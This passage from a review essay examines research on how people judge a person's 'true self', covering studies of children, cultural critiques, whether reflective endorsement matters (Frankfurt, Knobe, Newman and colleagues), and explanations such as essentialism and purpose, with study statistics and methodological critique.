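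*People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits* reports four preregistered studies, with 2,911 participants, in which people did not always think that a life of moral excellence brings a person closest to their true self. Participants preferred a balance of pursuits. They saw morality as constraining behavior and artistic pursuits as offering freedom from convention.

### Children

Most of the research on children also uses the identity method, so it has the same ambiguity. For *Who am I?* (2018), Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues interviewed American children aged 8 to 10 in a museum. The children heard about a pill that changed one thing about a person, and pointed to one of five stick figures of increasing size to show how much the person would change overall. In the first experiment, the 62 children, like adults, thought a new view on something like hitting would change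 a person more than a new view on a controversial question, such as whether it is all right to tell a kind lie.

The second experiment specified the direction of the change. Some characters went from thinking that stealing was wrong to thinking it was okay, and others changed the opposite way. The 170 adults rated the change for the worse as slightly bigger, 3.57 against 3.42 on a five-point scale. The children rated the change for the worse 3.46 and the change for the better 3.63, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The researchers had time to test only 27 children and suggest that a larger sample might have revealed a difference. It might have, but the children's averages leaned the opposite way from the adults', so a larger sample would have to reverse that difference to match the adult pattern.

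In a larger study covering a wider range of ages, Jirout Košová and colleagues asked 217 Czech children aged 6 to 15 to imagine that a friend or another person had changed inside a science-fiction chamber, and to say how much this altered "the most crucial aspect of the person". The researchers converted each child's answers to standard scores, so that zero was that child's own average. Moral changes for the worse scored 1.08 and moral changes for the better −0.07. The importance of moral traits relative to other traits also grew with age, most clearly between the 6-to-8 and 9-to-11 age groups.

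The paper's conclusion that children see the true self as inherently good seems stronger than its questions allow, because the good and bad changes were not equal in size. The bad moral changes were becoming cruel to others and no longer loving one's friends, while the good ones were becoming nicer and accepting as a friend someone the person used to dislike. Becoming cruel is a bigger change than becoming nicer, whatever one believes about true selves. Children also judged changes for the worse as more disruptive in every other category except appearance. Forgetting one's life experiences scored 0.67 and gaining a super-memory scored −0.28. That gap is nearly as wide as the moral one, yet nobody explains it by saying that the true self has an excellent memory.

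Strohminger and colleagues mention a different kind of evidence, that both children and adults expect people's traits to improve over time. Americans and Japanese people, for instance, expect unkindness and poor eyesight to correct themselves. They take this as a sign that people implicitly believe the good trait is the person's deeper nature. But people could also be generalizing from watching children grow up, at least in the case of unkindness.

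### People who seem bad deep down

In 2017 the International Cognition & Culture Institute ran an online journal club on the review by Strohminger and colleagues, and several commentators doubted that the pattern is universal. In *Anthropological doubts about the moral “true self”*, Radu Umbres, who had done fieldwork in a Romanian village, objected that the foreign samples were all university students. He argued that students in Bogotá or Tomsk probably understand what a psychologist wants from them much as Americans do, and have absorbed Western ideas about the self. He would rather test people in small-scale societies who have had little Western-style schooling.

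In *Nina Strohminger's response*, Strohminger accepted that students may differ from rural people. She wrote that she and her coauthors claimed only that the pattern was robust across cultures, not that it was universal, although their review calls several features of the true self "culturally invariant" on the available evidence. She also pointed out that the research showing cultural differences in the ordinary self relies on students too. This is a good reply to the suspicion that students everywhere are alike, since the students in the 2018 paper described themselves differently from the Americans, but it provides little evidence about people in a Romanian village.

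Lawrence Hirschfeld objected to the concept of a true self in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Truth and consequences*. He regards the independent, authentic "me" as a peculiar convention of a small and wealthy group, and thinks that most people understand themselves through their roles and commitments to others. Strohminger asked him for evidence. In the institute's *“True self” Journal Club General Discussion* (2017), Noga Arikha made a similar objection on historical grounds. She argued that the lone authentic individual is largely a product of Romanticism, and that for a long time the true self was the social self, with its rules and duties. Even if she is right, the good-true-self pattern might have existed in another form, because a man whose true self is a dutiful son has a good true self by his society's standards.

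Umbres's examples of people judged bad at the core are harder to accommodate. His villagers described some people as truly immoral deep down and avoided them even when they seemed to behave well, while regarding relatives and friends as fundamentally good. The misanthropy scale would miss this attitude because its items concern people in general. In another study, Romanian peasants expected a child born to Roma parents and adopted by Romanians to develop traits they associated with Roma, including a lack of inhibition against stealing. Umbres also cites Nazi antisemites, who believed that law-abiding Jews hid an evil nature.

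Strohminger replied that, according to research by De Freitas and Mina Cikara, encouraging people to think about the true selves of outgroup members makes their attitudes less negative. She allowed that some groups may be so hated that people see them as bad at their core, which would be an important limit on the pattern. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may attribute a bad essence to a despised group but a good one to each member they consider individually. The case of the adopted child is hard to square with this suggestion, because the peasants were judging an individual. But they may think that a child can inherit a tendency to steal without it being part of who the child really is, and they weren't asked about that.

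Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, raised the case of hypocrites in the general discussion. Tartuffe, the pious fraud in Molière's play, seems excellent on the surface but has an evil deeper self. People watch for hypocrites because trusting one can harm them, whereas participants in an experiment risk nothing by thinking well of a fictional stranger. Sperber therefore suspects that the tendency to see other people's true selves as good may partly be an artifact of the experiments, and he proposed studying how people understand hypocrisy. The 2014 stories don't test this, because they describe men whose behavior changed and never a man whose good behavior was a front.

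People can accept that someone has a bad true self if an experimenter says so. When Strohminger and colleagues wrote their review, telling participants this outright was the only manipulation that had removed the pattern. Even then, participants saw the true self as bad less strongly than they see it as good when told nothing. Strohminger and colleagues suggest that observers might regard psychopaths as bad deep down without any prompting.

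Victoria Fomina's commentary *The True Self, Supernatural Agents, and the Problem of Evil* (International Cognition & Culture Institute) led Strohminger to wonder about demons, because nobody had tested how people judge their true selves. Valerie Umscheid and colleagues at the University of Michigan have since tested judgments of fictional villains in three studies, whose participants included 434 children (Medical Xpress, 2022). Both children and adults said villains were good inside more often than they said heroes were bad inside. But the press account describes villains as seeming only "a little less evil" inside than they appear outside, so people can think a villain is better than he looks and still think he is bad.

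## Does it matter whether the person endorses the impulse on reflection?

Most of the people in the stories so far are not described as being in conflict with themselves. Pierpont, however, rejected his desire for men. On Frankfurt's view, that rejection put the desire outside his true self. But if people judge the true self by moral goodness, his rejection should make little difference to their judgments.

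The unwilling addict can't show which view people hold. His craving is both bad and unwelcome to him, so either view leaves it out of his true self. Researchers need stories about people who reject a good impulse or are at ease with a bad one. The five experiments in which Newman and colleagues looked at values, happiness, willpower and blame include stories for all four combinations:

| | The impulse is good | The impulse is bad |
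|---|---|---|
| The person rejects it | Jim feels drawn to racial equality and wishes he didn't. Participants leaned toward saying that his true self was drawing him. | Jim feels drawn to racial discrimination and wishes he didn't. Participants leaned slightly against saying that his true self was drawing him. |
| The person is content with it | Maria is satisfied with a life devoted to her children. Participants were undecided about whether she felt differently deep down. | Maria is satisfied with a life of chasing celebrities and neglecting her friends. Participants leaned toward saying that she felt differently deep down. |

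If endorsement determines what people count as part of the true self, they should include the impulses in the bottom row and exclude those in the top row. If goodness does, they should include the impulses on the left and exclude those on the right. The answers fit the second prediction better. But the rows come from separate experiments that asked different questions, so we can't tell whether endorsement matters by comparing their figures.

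### A preacher and a humanist

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) used Pierpont's conflict in their third experiment. Each participant read about a man called Mark, either an evangelical preacher who desired other men or a secular humanist who felt disgust toward gay people. Both versions of Mark openly admitted the conflict and called it a personal struggle. Participants said whether Mark's belief was part of his true self, and then whether they considered themselves liberal or conservative.

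According to Knobe, the overwhelming majority of liberals thought the humanist's belief was part of his true self. Conservatives tended to think that his disgust came from his true self and that he had picked up the belief from a politically correct culture. The pattern reversed for the preacher. Liberals tended to think that his Christian belief had hidden a true self that could fall in love with another man, while conservatives tended to think that the belief was part of his true self and that he had acquired the desire from other people or from society.

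People can easily imagine that a belief or a feeling came from someone else, so both groups had a way to dismiss whichever side they disliked. But these reasons are Knobe's interpretation of answers to a yes-or-no question, and participants may have had others. The question also covered only the belief, so the result doesn't show how many participants thought both sides of the conflict belonged to Mark.

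Lee and Feldman left this experiment out of their replication because it involved religion, a topic they considered sensitive and fast-changing in the United States, and because the first two experiments had simpler designs. Their results therefore provide no evidence about inner conflict.

The closest thing to a replication is an experiment in *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul*, which accompany a paper on conflicts between gut feeling and careful thought. The 409 participants read about four people who each had a gut feeling about abortion, global warming, monogamy or patriotism, but came to the opposite view after thinking for a long time. The gut feeling was always liberal for some participants and always conservative for the rest. Participants then chose what each person truly preferred. In this table, a score of 4 means siding with the gut in all four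 stories, and −4 means siding with careful thought in all four.

| Participants | Gut feeling is liberal | Gut feeling is conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 1.71 | −0.02 |
| Conservatives | 0.31 | 1.14 |

Each group was more inclined to see a gut feeling as the person's true preference when it agreed with that feeling, as Newman, Bloom and Knobe reported. But on average, neither group sided with careful thought, even when it led to a conclusion the group approved of. When the gut feeling was conservative and the considered view liberal, liberals split almost evenly between the two. People seem to favor feeling by default, and their moral views then strengthen or cancel that tendency. Frankfurt's theory would suggest that they favor careful thought instead.

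Participants also advised each person on how to find out what they truly preferred. Among liberals, 56 percent recommended listening to the gut when it was liberal, and 56 percent recommended thinking for a long time when the gut was conservative. Among conservatives, 62 percent recommended listening to the gut when it was conservative, and 59 percent recommended thinking for a long time when it was liberal. Hardly anyone recommended doing what others would do. People apparently believe they have a theory about where true preferences come from, but they change it from story to story to get the answer they already favor.

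These stories test endorsement only approximately, because someone who has a gut feeling against abortion and decides after long thought to support a woman's right to choose need not disapprove of the feeling or wish it gone, whereas Pierpont did feel that way about his impulse.

### What Jim values

Jim does wish that his feelings would go away. His case comes from a 2009 paper in which Knobe and the philosopher Erica Roedder asked what it takes for a person to value something. Philosophers have mostly answered that the person must approve of it in a more reflective way than simply wanting it. David Lewis thought that the person must want to want it, and Michael Smith that the person must believe it to be good.

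In one version of the story, modeled on Huckleberry Finn, Jim agrees with the extremely racist culture he lives in and believes that he ought to advance his own race at the expense of others. Yet he sometimes feels a pull in the opposite direction, gives in to it and ends up fostering equality. In the other version, Jim agrees with his culture's belief in equality and regrets his pull toward discrimination. On both Lewis's and Smith's accounts, neither man values what he feels drawn to. Knobe and Roedder's participants tended to say that the racist Jim did value racial equality, but that the other Jim did not value discrimination.

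Newman and colleagues gave 54 undergraduates these stories and the question about the true self. Lower numbers mean more agreement.

| Statement | Jim is drawn to equality | Jim is drawn to discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him toward it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him toward it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him toward it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

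Participants who read different versions agreed about what Jim felt and believed, but differed about his values and his true self. This rules out the explanation that people simply doubt anyone could sincerely believe in racial discrimination.

The true-self ratings fall on either side of the scale's midpoint of 5, and both are close to it. Participants mildly agreed that Jim's true self was drawing him toward equality and mildly disagreed that it was drawing him toward discrimination, so they did not sharply separate the two pulls into one that came from his true self and one that didn't. The stories may also favor the impulse in both versions. Jim's belief always matches his society's, so readers who think of the surface self as what people learn from society have a reason to trust his feelings, whether good or bad.

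The true-self ratings differ by roughly 0.8 standard deviations, but about 27 people read each version, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 1.3.

Newman and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third, to test whether beliefs about the true self explain judgments about values. When they held the true-self ratings constant, the standardized effect of the story's direction on the valuing ratings fell from 0.50 to 0.34, so about two thirds of it remained. The ratings of Jim's feelings and beliefs explained none of the effect.

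A mediation analysis also can't show which judgment came first. Participants rated Jim's values before they saw the question about his true self. Those who had just said that Jim valued equality may have answered the next question to be consistent.

### A bad life without regrets

The bottom row of the first table shows the second experiment, on happiness. Psychologists largely agree that a happy person has plenty of positive emotion, has little negative emotion and is highly satisfied with life. Maria meets all three criteria in both versions of her story. She feels good almost every day, and whenever she thinks about her life she concludes that she is highly satisfied with it. In one version she is a busy mother who makes time for her old friends. In the other she wants to live like a celebrity in Los Angeles and no longer cares about being honest or nice to her friends unless they know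 someone famous.

Newman and colleagues gave 161 adults one of eight such stories, taken from earlier research on happiness. The other pairs were a nurse who helps or poisons patients, a janitor who assists disabled students or steals from students, and a man who cares for his niece or molests her. Participants rated the good characters' happiness at 6.25 out of 7 and the bad characters' at 5.21. They agreed more strongly that the bad characters felt very differently about their lives deep down (5.35, against 3.93 for the good characters).

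Overall, participants accepted that the bad characters were happy, since 5.21 is well above the midpoint, but many also suspected that the characters were unhappy deep down. Nothing in the stories supports this suspicion, and each character has thought about her life and approved of it. If endorsement settled the matter, participants would have no reason to suspect hidden unhappiness.

People could reach the same answer in other ways. It is hard to believe that a nurse who poisons her patients feels wonderful about it, so a reader may conclude that she is deceiving herself without assuming that everyone is good deep down. In *The Roles of Judgments About Fittingness and the True Self*, Prinzing, Earp and Knobe consider another possibility, that people hesitate to call a bad person happy because happiness doesn't fit her life. On that explanation, people would be judging whether she has earned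 the emotion rather than whether she feels it.

### Breaking a resolution

The third experiment used the stories about John, an assassin or robber who resolves either to quit or to carry on, then does the opposite the next day. Paulo Sousa and Carlos Mauro wrote them to test the usual philosophical account of weakness of will, on which a weak-willed person acts against what she intends or believes to be best. John does this in both versions. Newman and colleagues recruited 139 adults, whose agreement that John had shown weakness of will averaged 5.73 when he went back to crime and 2.74 when he gave it up.

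Newman and colleagues attribute the gap to judgments about John's true self, but the true-self ratings support this only modestly. Participants agreed slightly more that John had gone against his true self when he returned to crime (3.42) than when he gave it up (2.67), but both averages are in the lower half of the scale. Most participants evidently did not think that an assassin who resolved to stop and then killed again for money had gone against his true self.

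Controlling for both the true-self ratings and the ratings of whether John had gone against his decision reduced the effect of the story's direction only from 0.66 to 0.60. Most of people's reluctance to call the reformed assassin weak therefore has another source, perhaps an unwillingness to criticize him. They were even slightly less willing to say that he had gone against his earlier decision when he gave up crime (5.90, against 6.36 in the other version), although he went against it equally in both versions.

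### Praise, blame and wanting the impulse

Only the fourth experiment measured both second-order desires and the true self. It built on a 2003 result from David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey. Their participants blamed a man less if uncontrollable anger made him smash a car window than if he did it calmly and deliberately. But they did not praise a man less if overwhelming sympathy made him give his only jacket to a homeless man in freezing weather. Pizarro and his colleagues suggested that second-order desires explained the difference. People may assume that a man who flies into a rage would rather not have such rages, and that a man overcome by sympathy is glad of it.

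Newman and colleagues repeated the study with 327 adults, who each read one of twelve stories. Besides the window and jacket stories, there were stories about a man who gives money away or steals, and about a mathematics teacher who encourages his female students or fails to call on them. Participants rated how much the act reflected the man's true self and how much he had wanted to have the impulse. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 9, and for bad acts the last column shows blame.

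| Act | Reflects his true self | He wanted the impulse | Praise or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, impulsive | 6.11 | 4.81 | 7.24 |
| Bad, deliberate | 7.11 | 6.18 | 7.93 |
| Good, impulsive | 7.14 | 5.53 | 6.66 |
| Good, deliberate | 7.18 | 6.76 | 6.96 |

As in 2003, impulsiveness reduced blame for bad acts and made no reliable difference to praise for good ones, though the difference between the two effects was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The true-self ratings followed a similar pattern, and in the mediation analysis they accounted for the difference. Ratings of whether the man wanted the impulse did not account for it, because they rose by about the same amount from impulsive to deliberate acts whether the act was bad (1.37 points) or good (1.23).

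This is good evidence against Pizarro's explanation of the asymmetry, but much weaker evidence that second-order desires have no influence on who people think someone really is. The question was also odd for half of the participants, who read that a man acted deliberately, with no mention of an impulse, and then had to say how much he wanted to have one.

The second row of the table fits poorly with the good-true-self pattern. Participants thought that deliberately smashing a window reflected a man's true self about as much as deliberately giving away a jacket (7.11 and 7.18). The moral difference appeared only when the man had lost control of himself. If people always placed bad conduct outside the true self, deliberately smashing the window should have scored well below deliberately giving away the jacket.

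People usually endorse what they do deliberately, so the result suggests that endorsement may matter for bad impulses. A bad act seems to count as fully a person's own only when it is deliberate, while a good act counts either way. That would explain why endorsement seems irrelevant in stories about rejected good impulses. But deliberateness is only a proxy for endorsement, since someone can plan a theft and despise himself for it.

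Some results also point the opposite way. Newman and colleagues cite research by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, who found that people blame someone more if he decides quickly to do harm than if he hesitates. Newman and colleagues reply that a quick decision can reveal or obscure a person's true self, depending on the context. That may be right, since a man who agrees to harm someone without a second thought shows something about himself that a man in a rage doesn't. But the reply could fit almost any finding about blame unless researchers also measure true-self judgments each time.

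### Telling people what he is really like

In the first four experiments, Newman and colleagues measured beliefs about the true self but did not change them. In the fifth, 570 adults first read a short biography of a man named John. In one version he was a fundamentally evil person with no compassion who sometimes did good things, and in the other he was fundamentally good but sometimes did bad things. In both, he went through a confused period in his twenties, with drugs, alcohol and friends whose characters were the opposite of his own. Participants then read one of the earlier stories as an episode from that time.

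Participants rated the evil John 5.82 and the good John 1.87 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant more evil, so the biography worked as intended. Across the four kinds of story, those who thought him evil were more willing to say that he valued discrimination, was happy in a bad life, showed weakness when he gave up crime, or deserved blame for an impulsive wrong. The overall difference was 0.29 standard deviations (p = 0.003).

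The happiness result helps answer one of the earlier doubts. If people were reluctant to call a bad person happy only because they didn't want to endorse his life, describing him as evil to the core should have made them more reluctant, but they rated him happier. It is also hard to see why happiness would fit an evil man better than a good one who has gone astray.

The effect was uneven, as the standardized differences show:

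| Judgment | Effect of reading that John is evil (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.53 |
| Blame | 0.35 |
| Weakness of will | 0.16 |
| Valuing | 0.10 |

With about 70 people in each group, an estimated effect of 0.10 is compatible with no effect and with a moderate one, and the four judgments did not differ significantly (p = 0.33). Still, the estimate is smallest for the story in which the person explicitly rejects his impulse. John is drawn toward discrimination, but he believes in equality and wishes he could stop feeling the pull. Learning that he was evil did little to make people say that he valued discrimination. Perhaps they took his rejection of the impulse seriously, or perhaps they could make no sense of a fundamentally evil man who was ashamed of his prejudice.

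The two versions of the biography also differ in John's remorse, not just his true self. The evil John "never felt the slightest amount" of remorse about his twenties, while the good John felt a great deal. Remorse is a way of rejecting one's own conduct on reflection, so readers of the two versions learned different things about what John endorsed. Frankfurt could say that this is why they answered differently.

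An experiment in *The Head, Heart, and Soul* gives cleaner evidence that belief in a good true self makes people see their own values in others. About 800 participants read about someone who was torn over abortion and whose true self was either fundamentally good or fundamentally bad. Participants' guesses about what the person truly preferred tended to follow their own views on abortion when the true self was good, but not when it was bad. Participants were also more likely to think the person had a true preference at all when the true self was good (66 percent against 51 percent). The match between participants' guesses and their own views did not depend on whether the person's gut or careful thought favored the participant's side.

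### Three versions of Sandra

Knobe (2024) draws the conclusion in his title, *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, from this research and supports it with three versions of an inner conflict. The classic version is the unwilling addict, here a woman named Sandra who craves heroin. Philosophers usually say that the craving is not part of her true self because she rejects it, and they debate what the rejection consists in.

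In the second version, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because many of her friends use the drug and joining them would be the easiest way to fit in. She rejects her aversion just as the first Sandra rejects her craving, but Knobe expects people to see the aversion as part of who she is. If they do, the first Sandra's rejection of her craving can't be why people see it as outside her true self. Knobe concludes that they see it that way because it is a craving for heroin, and that it is "cheating" to test the importance of second-order desires with examples of this sort.

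For a fair test, Knobe wants a desire that readers consider neither good nor bad. In his third example, Sandra is a student torn between two majors. She has a strong desire to study A, and sometimes stays up at night reading about it or writing about it in her journal. Whenever she thinks it over, she decides that this is a big mistake and that she should concentrate on B. Knobe says that most people will see the desire for A as coming from her true self. Endorsement would then count against a desire, if it counts at all.

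He also guesses that philosophers were misled because the urges people completely reject are usually bad. People therefore learn to associate rejecting a desire with its being outside the true self, even though only its badness leads them to see it that way.

The argument isolates the right question, but his stories are less balanced than they look. The second Sandra wants to lose her aversion only to fit in, which is the standard example of a superficial motive. A closer mirror image would give her a reason of her own, such as a sincere belief that heroin would make her a better musician. The third Sandra reads and writes about A at night because she wants to, but readers learn only that she thinks she should study B. They may choose A because the story shows that she loves it. Many people also think it is good to follow one's passion, so moral approval may still influence their judgments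 in the neutral case.

*Addiction, Identity, Morality* bears on Knobe's claim that the craving falls outside the true self because it is for heroin. In one of its studies, a character called Jim took either a good or a bad drug, which made him either morally better or morally worse. With either drug, participants judged him much further from his true self when he became worse than when he became better. This supports the general idea that goodness matters, but suggests that the drug itself matters less than its effect on the person's character.

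### Intuition against deliberation

Knobe reports no data on the choice of major, so the evidence must come from research on how people regard intuitive and deliberate choices. Much of it supports the direction of his claim. Strohminger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people considered feelings more a part of the self than cooler mental states. In research by Sam Maglio and Taly Reich, described in Live Science's *When You Go with Your Gut, You Feel Like You*, people who relied on their gut felt more strongly that the choice reflected their true self and were more certain of the choice afterward.

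Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, argue that this association helps explain why people often avoid careful analysis when it would help them. In the first of five preregistered experiments, 654 participants said how people should decide in various areas of life, and their answers depended on the area. Someone who deliberates over a romantic partner, for instance, may seem inauthentic. *You Should Really Think This Through*, an earlier report of the work, adds an experiment in which 555 participants judged a person's authenticity differently depending on whether he had chosen by intuition or deliberation. The areas where this difference was larger closely matched those where people had recommended intuition.

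The main experiment in *The Head, Heart, and Soul* tested intuition and goodness together. About 1,200 participants considered choices where a person's gut and head disagreed. Four of the choices were neutral, such as whether to have a coffee or buy a sandwich, and in four others one option was bad, such as taking a drug or stealing the sandwich. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the person truly preferred an option.

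Participants thought the person truly preferred the action slightly more when the gut favored it (3.44) than when the head did (3.18), a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. The difference between neutral and bad actions was about five times as large (3.98 against 2.63). The gut's advantage was clear when the story mentioned the person's careful thoughts before his gut feeling, but it almost vanished when the order was reversed.

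Another of the studies is closer to Sandra's predicament because it asked about choices between two acceptable things. About 800 participants considered someone torn between a Mac and a PC, a horror film and a romance, an aisle seat and a window seat, or a cat and a dog, or between two positions on a political issue. Participants gave more weight to gut feelings here, and more for the neutral choices than for the political ones. Their own politics made a smaller difference (0.20 standard deviations between Democrats and Republicans) than one might expect from Newman, Bloom and Knobe's experiment.

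The kind of decision also seems to matter. Among participants in the main experiment who named the gut or the head as the source of a person's true preference, about 60 percent chose the gut when the decision was about coffee, and 48 percent did when it was about changing suppliers at work. Choosing a major is partly a matter of taste and partly a career decision, so it isn't obvious whether most people would choose the gut or the head.

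People also vary in how much they trust their reason. *True to which self?* reports eleven studies with 3,264 participants on resisting or giving in to temptation. The more a person relied on reason instead of feelings, the more satisfied she was with restraint. People also tend to regard their own considered attitudes toward social groups as more authentic than their automatic ones, but they don't do this for other people's attitudes. Some evidence suggests that people in Eastern cultures think deliberate choices reflect their true selves better than intuitive ones do. The tendency to associate the true self with feeling may therefore be partly specific to Western participants judging strangers.

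### Does endorsement count for anything?

Knobe's title says that second-order desires are not what matters. If he means that they don't decide the question alone, the evidence is fairly strong. Participants in several experiments judged an impulse that someone had rejected, and they saw it as more truly that person's own when they themselves approved of it. That result doesn't depend on any single sample or on the subject of homosexuality.

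If he means that endorsement has no effect at all, there is little evidence for that. No experiment in this research compares answers to the same question about two people with the same impulse, one who rejects it and one who welcomes it. The studies of neutral choices come closest, but a man who prefers a cat on instinct and a dog after thinking about it hasn't disapproved of his liking for cats. A null result would also be weak evidence without a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the gut's advantage in the neutral and bad choices, researchers would need nearly 500 people per group, and Newman and colleagues had 27 in the experiment about Jim.

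The praise-and-blame experiment offers the best existing clue, and it suggests that a person's approval of their own impulse matters when the conduct is bad but not when it is good. Pierpont's life provides a way to check this, because he rejected his desire for men as a preacher and later accepted it. If the suggestion is right, people who see nothing wrong with the desire should think it was truly his in both periods. People who think it sinful should be more willing to call it truly his after he stopped fighting it.

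## Why do people judge this way?

There are several explanations for why people judge the true self largely by what they themselves think morally good, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Why good traits seem deeper | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated thinking | Believing that people are good is comforting or useful | The pattern should fade for things that nobody needs to think well of |
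| Essentialism | People assume that things have a hidden nature, and that this nature is good | The same pattern should appear for nations, bands and papers |
| Purpose | A thing's nature is what it is for, and people are for being good | A good change that defeats a thing's purpose should not count as true to it |
| Social bonds | People depend on each other's moral traits | Moral traits should matter more than other good traits |
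| Inference from oneself | Observers assume that strangers care about what they care about | Facts about the stranger should displace the assumption |
| Praise | Calling something "true" is a compliment | The pattern should vanish when the question leaves no room for praise |

### Comfort and vanity

Strohminger and colleagues suggest that believing in other people's goodness might improve well-being or help people trust each other. Gloria Origgi and Ophelia Deroy proposed explanations closer to vanity in the 2017 journal club. Origgi thought the true self protects a person's reputation, and Deroy wondered whether it is just the optimism people show about their own abilities. Strohminger replied that people also see others' true selves as good, which vanity can't explain.

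Her reply shows that vanity isn't the whole explanation, but vanity does play some part. *My True Self is Better Than Yours* (Zhang and Alicke, 2020) reports five studies in which people rated their own true selves above other people's. Guenther and coauthors (2023) go further and conclude that the authentic self "is largely the self-enhancing self". Lee and Feldman's participants also rated their own true selves higher than the average person's. But they still saw the average person's true self as far more good than bad, which vanity explains much less well.

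The idea that people see true selves as good because they wish to think well of everybody fits badly with how they judge strangers. Strohminger and colleagues cite research in which people gave a stranger's bad traits more weight than his good ones. A motive to trust others would presumably soften those judgments too. A defender could answer that believing in someone's hidden goodness carries no risk, since a person can think a swindler is good deep down and still refuse to lend him money.

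Even so, the wish to see people as good should weaken when there is a reason to think badly of someone. A news item from the Association for Psychological Science quotes De Freitas and Cikara, who found that people see their own group as mostly good and other groups as mostly bad, but that "neither is viewed as rotten to the core". That counts against the motivational explanation. But the evidence is mixed, because the Romanian villagers Umbres studied did regard some people as immoral deep down.

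### Nations, bands and a physics paper

Judgments about nonhuman things offer a cleaner test, because people have little reason to comfort themselves by believing that a conference is good deep down. For *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues wrote stories about a nation, a band, a university, a medical conference and a physics paper. Each started out as a mixture of good and bad, and the proportions then reversed. In one story, the government of a country called Bellshore taught people to speak freely in most regions and to discriminate in the rest. Later it taught discrimination in most regions. Other participants read about the opposite change.

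The 234 participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the thing was no longer the same. They agreed more when it had become worse (5.67 on average) than when it had become better (4.99). Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to think that even an improved Bellshore was no longer the same.

In a second study, 244 people read about a scout club and a conference that moved in a liberal or a conservative direction. The more conservative participants were, the more they thought the original club or conference had ceased to exist after a liberal change (r = 0.25). The correlation was reversed for conservative changes (r = −0.24). These correlations are modest, but they match what Newman, Bloom and Knobe found for judgments about people.

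A third study, with 216 participants, added a question about whether the thing still reflected its "true essence". Participants thought it no longer did after a change for the worse (5.36) and leaned toward thinking it still did after a change for the better (3.73). These answers statistically accounted for the difference in identity ratings, while answers about whether Bellshore still counted as a country did not. This result adds less than it seems to, because saying that something no longer reflects the original's essence is close to saying that it is no longer the same thing.

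The stories also have a flaw. The one about the band describes its bad songs as "very superficial and commercial", so readers looking for what lies deep in the band can rule those songs out from the description.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to be attached to a belief that science papers have good souls, so the pattern must come from how people think about individual things in general. But people might have formed the habit with human beings and extended it to things that resemble them. To check this, the researchers asked 64 people how similar each thing was to a person. In the first study, the effect was larger for things that seemed less like people (r = −0.98), and in the third, the correlation was not reliable. These results don't support the idea of an extended habit, but they can't exclude it because each correlation rests on only five things.

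These studies show that the pattern can arise without any wish to think well of people, though such a wish may still add to it when people judge each other. None of the stories was about a human being, so we can't tell from them whether the effect is larger for people than for things.

### Hidden natures

Psychological essentialism is the tendency to believe that things have an underlying nature that makes them what they are. People who think this way about cats assume that all cats share something deeper than whiskers and fur. Strohminger and colleagues think belief in a true self may be an example, in which people assume that each person has a hidden nature of their own.

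*The Essence of the Individual* (Christy, Schlegel and Cimpian, 2017) reports eight studies with 2,974 participants. People described the true self much as they describe other essences, as unchanging, clearly bounded and rooted in biology. Those who believed more strongly in true selves also held more essentialist beliefs about other things, for example that girls are a fundamentally distinct kind of person.

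Andrew Christy describes the most informative of these experiments in an article for general readers. Participants read a made-up newspaper story about gender. In one version, people in every period and culture had recognized men and women as fundamentally distinct. In another, ideas about gender had varied a great deal. Participants who read the first version then believed more strongly that their own identity had an essential core, although the story was not about individual selves. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is better evidence of a shared way of thinking than the correlations are.

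But all of this concerns whether people believe in a true self, not why they think it is good. Christy made the same point in the second round of reviews published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, objecting that Lee and Feldman had cited his work to support the wrong claim. People can believe that a group has a bad essence, as the antisemites Umbres mentions believed about Jews. So essentialism explains the pattern only if people also assume that essences are good unless they have a reason to think otherwise.

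There is some evidence for that claim beyond the studies of nations and bands. Strohminger and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Haslam, Bastian and Bissett, in which people treated desirable personality traits as more essential than undesirable ones. They also cite several studies in which the more positive a trait was, the more likely people were to place it in the true self, whether or not it was a moral trait. If people treat anything good as deeper, including a good memory, that would explain the odd result that the Czech children thought forgetting one's life would change a person more than gaining a super-memory.

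Strohminger and colleagues conclude that observers attribute to the true self whatever they themselves value. They support this with evidence that people with above-average psychopathy scores do not treat morality as the most important trait when judging whether someone is still the same person. On this view, misanthropes still value goodness but don't expect to find much of it in people. The same rule then covers both groups, as well as liberals and conservatives. However, it summarizes the findings more than it explains them, because it leaves open why people find what they value at the core of things.

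### What a thing is for

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that purpose may explain these judgments. If the purpose of a physics paper is to make sound contributions to science, its unsupported claims fall short of what it is supposed to be. In the same way, people may think that the purpose of human beings is to be good.

A change can be good and still defeat a thing's purpose, so Rose, Schaffer and Tobia could study goodness and purpose separately in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*. In one of their stories, a German university of the Nazi period gives up teaching and becomes an organization that helps Jews. Other stories were about a band, a physics paper and a hedge trimmer. In each study, between 168 and 203 people who had answered the comprehension questions correctly rated the thing's survival, its moral quality and how well the change fitted its "true purpose".

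The result was clearest for Snippy, which participants thought had survived better when its new owner still trimmed hedges with it (4.68 out of 7) than when he made it the center of a sculpture (3.45). It made no difference whether the change was for the better (3.95) or the worse (4.09). Rose and colleagues then used a computer to search for the network of causes that best fitted the ratings. In all four studies, only ratings of purpose had a direct effect on judgments of survival.

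The search is less decisive than it sounds, because participants gave all the ratings in one sitting and the program could choose only among causes the researchers had measured. In the band study, an ordinary regression found that moral ratings predicted survival even after taking purpose into account (0.22, compared with 0.49 for purpose). The search accounted for this by treating survival as a cause of the moral ratings. Rose and colleagues also acknowledge that the phrase "true purpose" may carry some approval, although they see no sign that it did.

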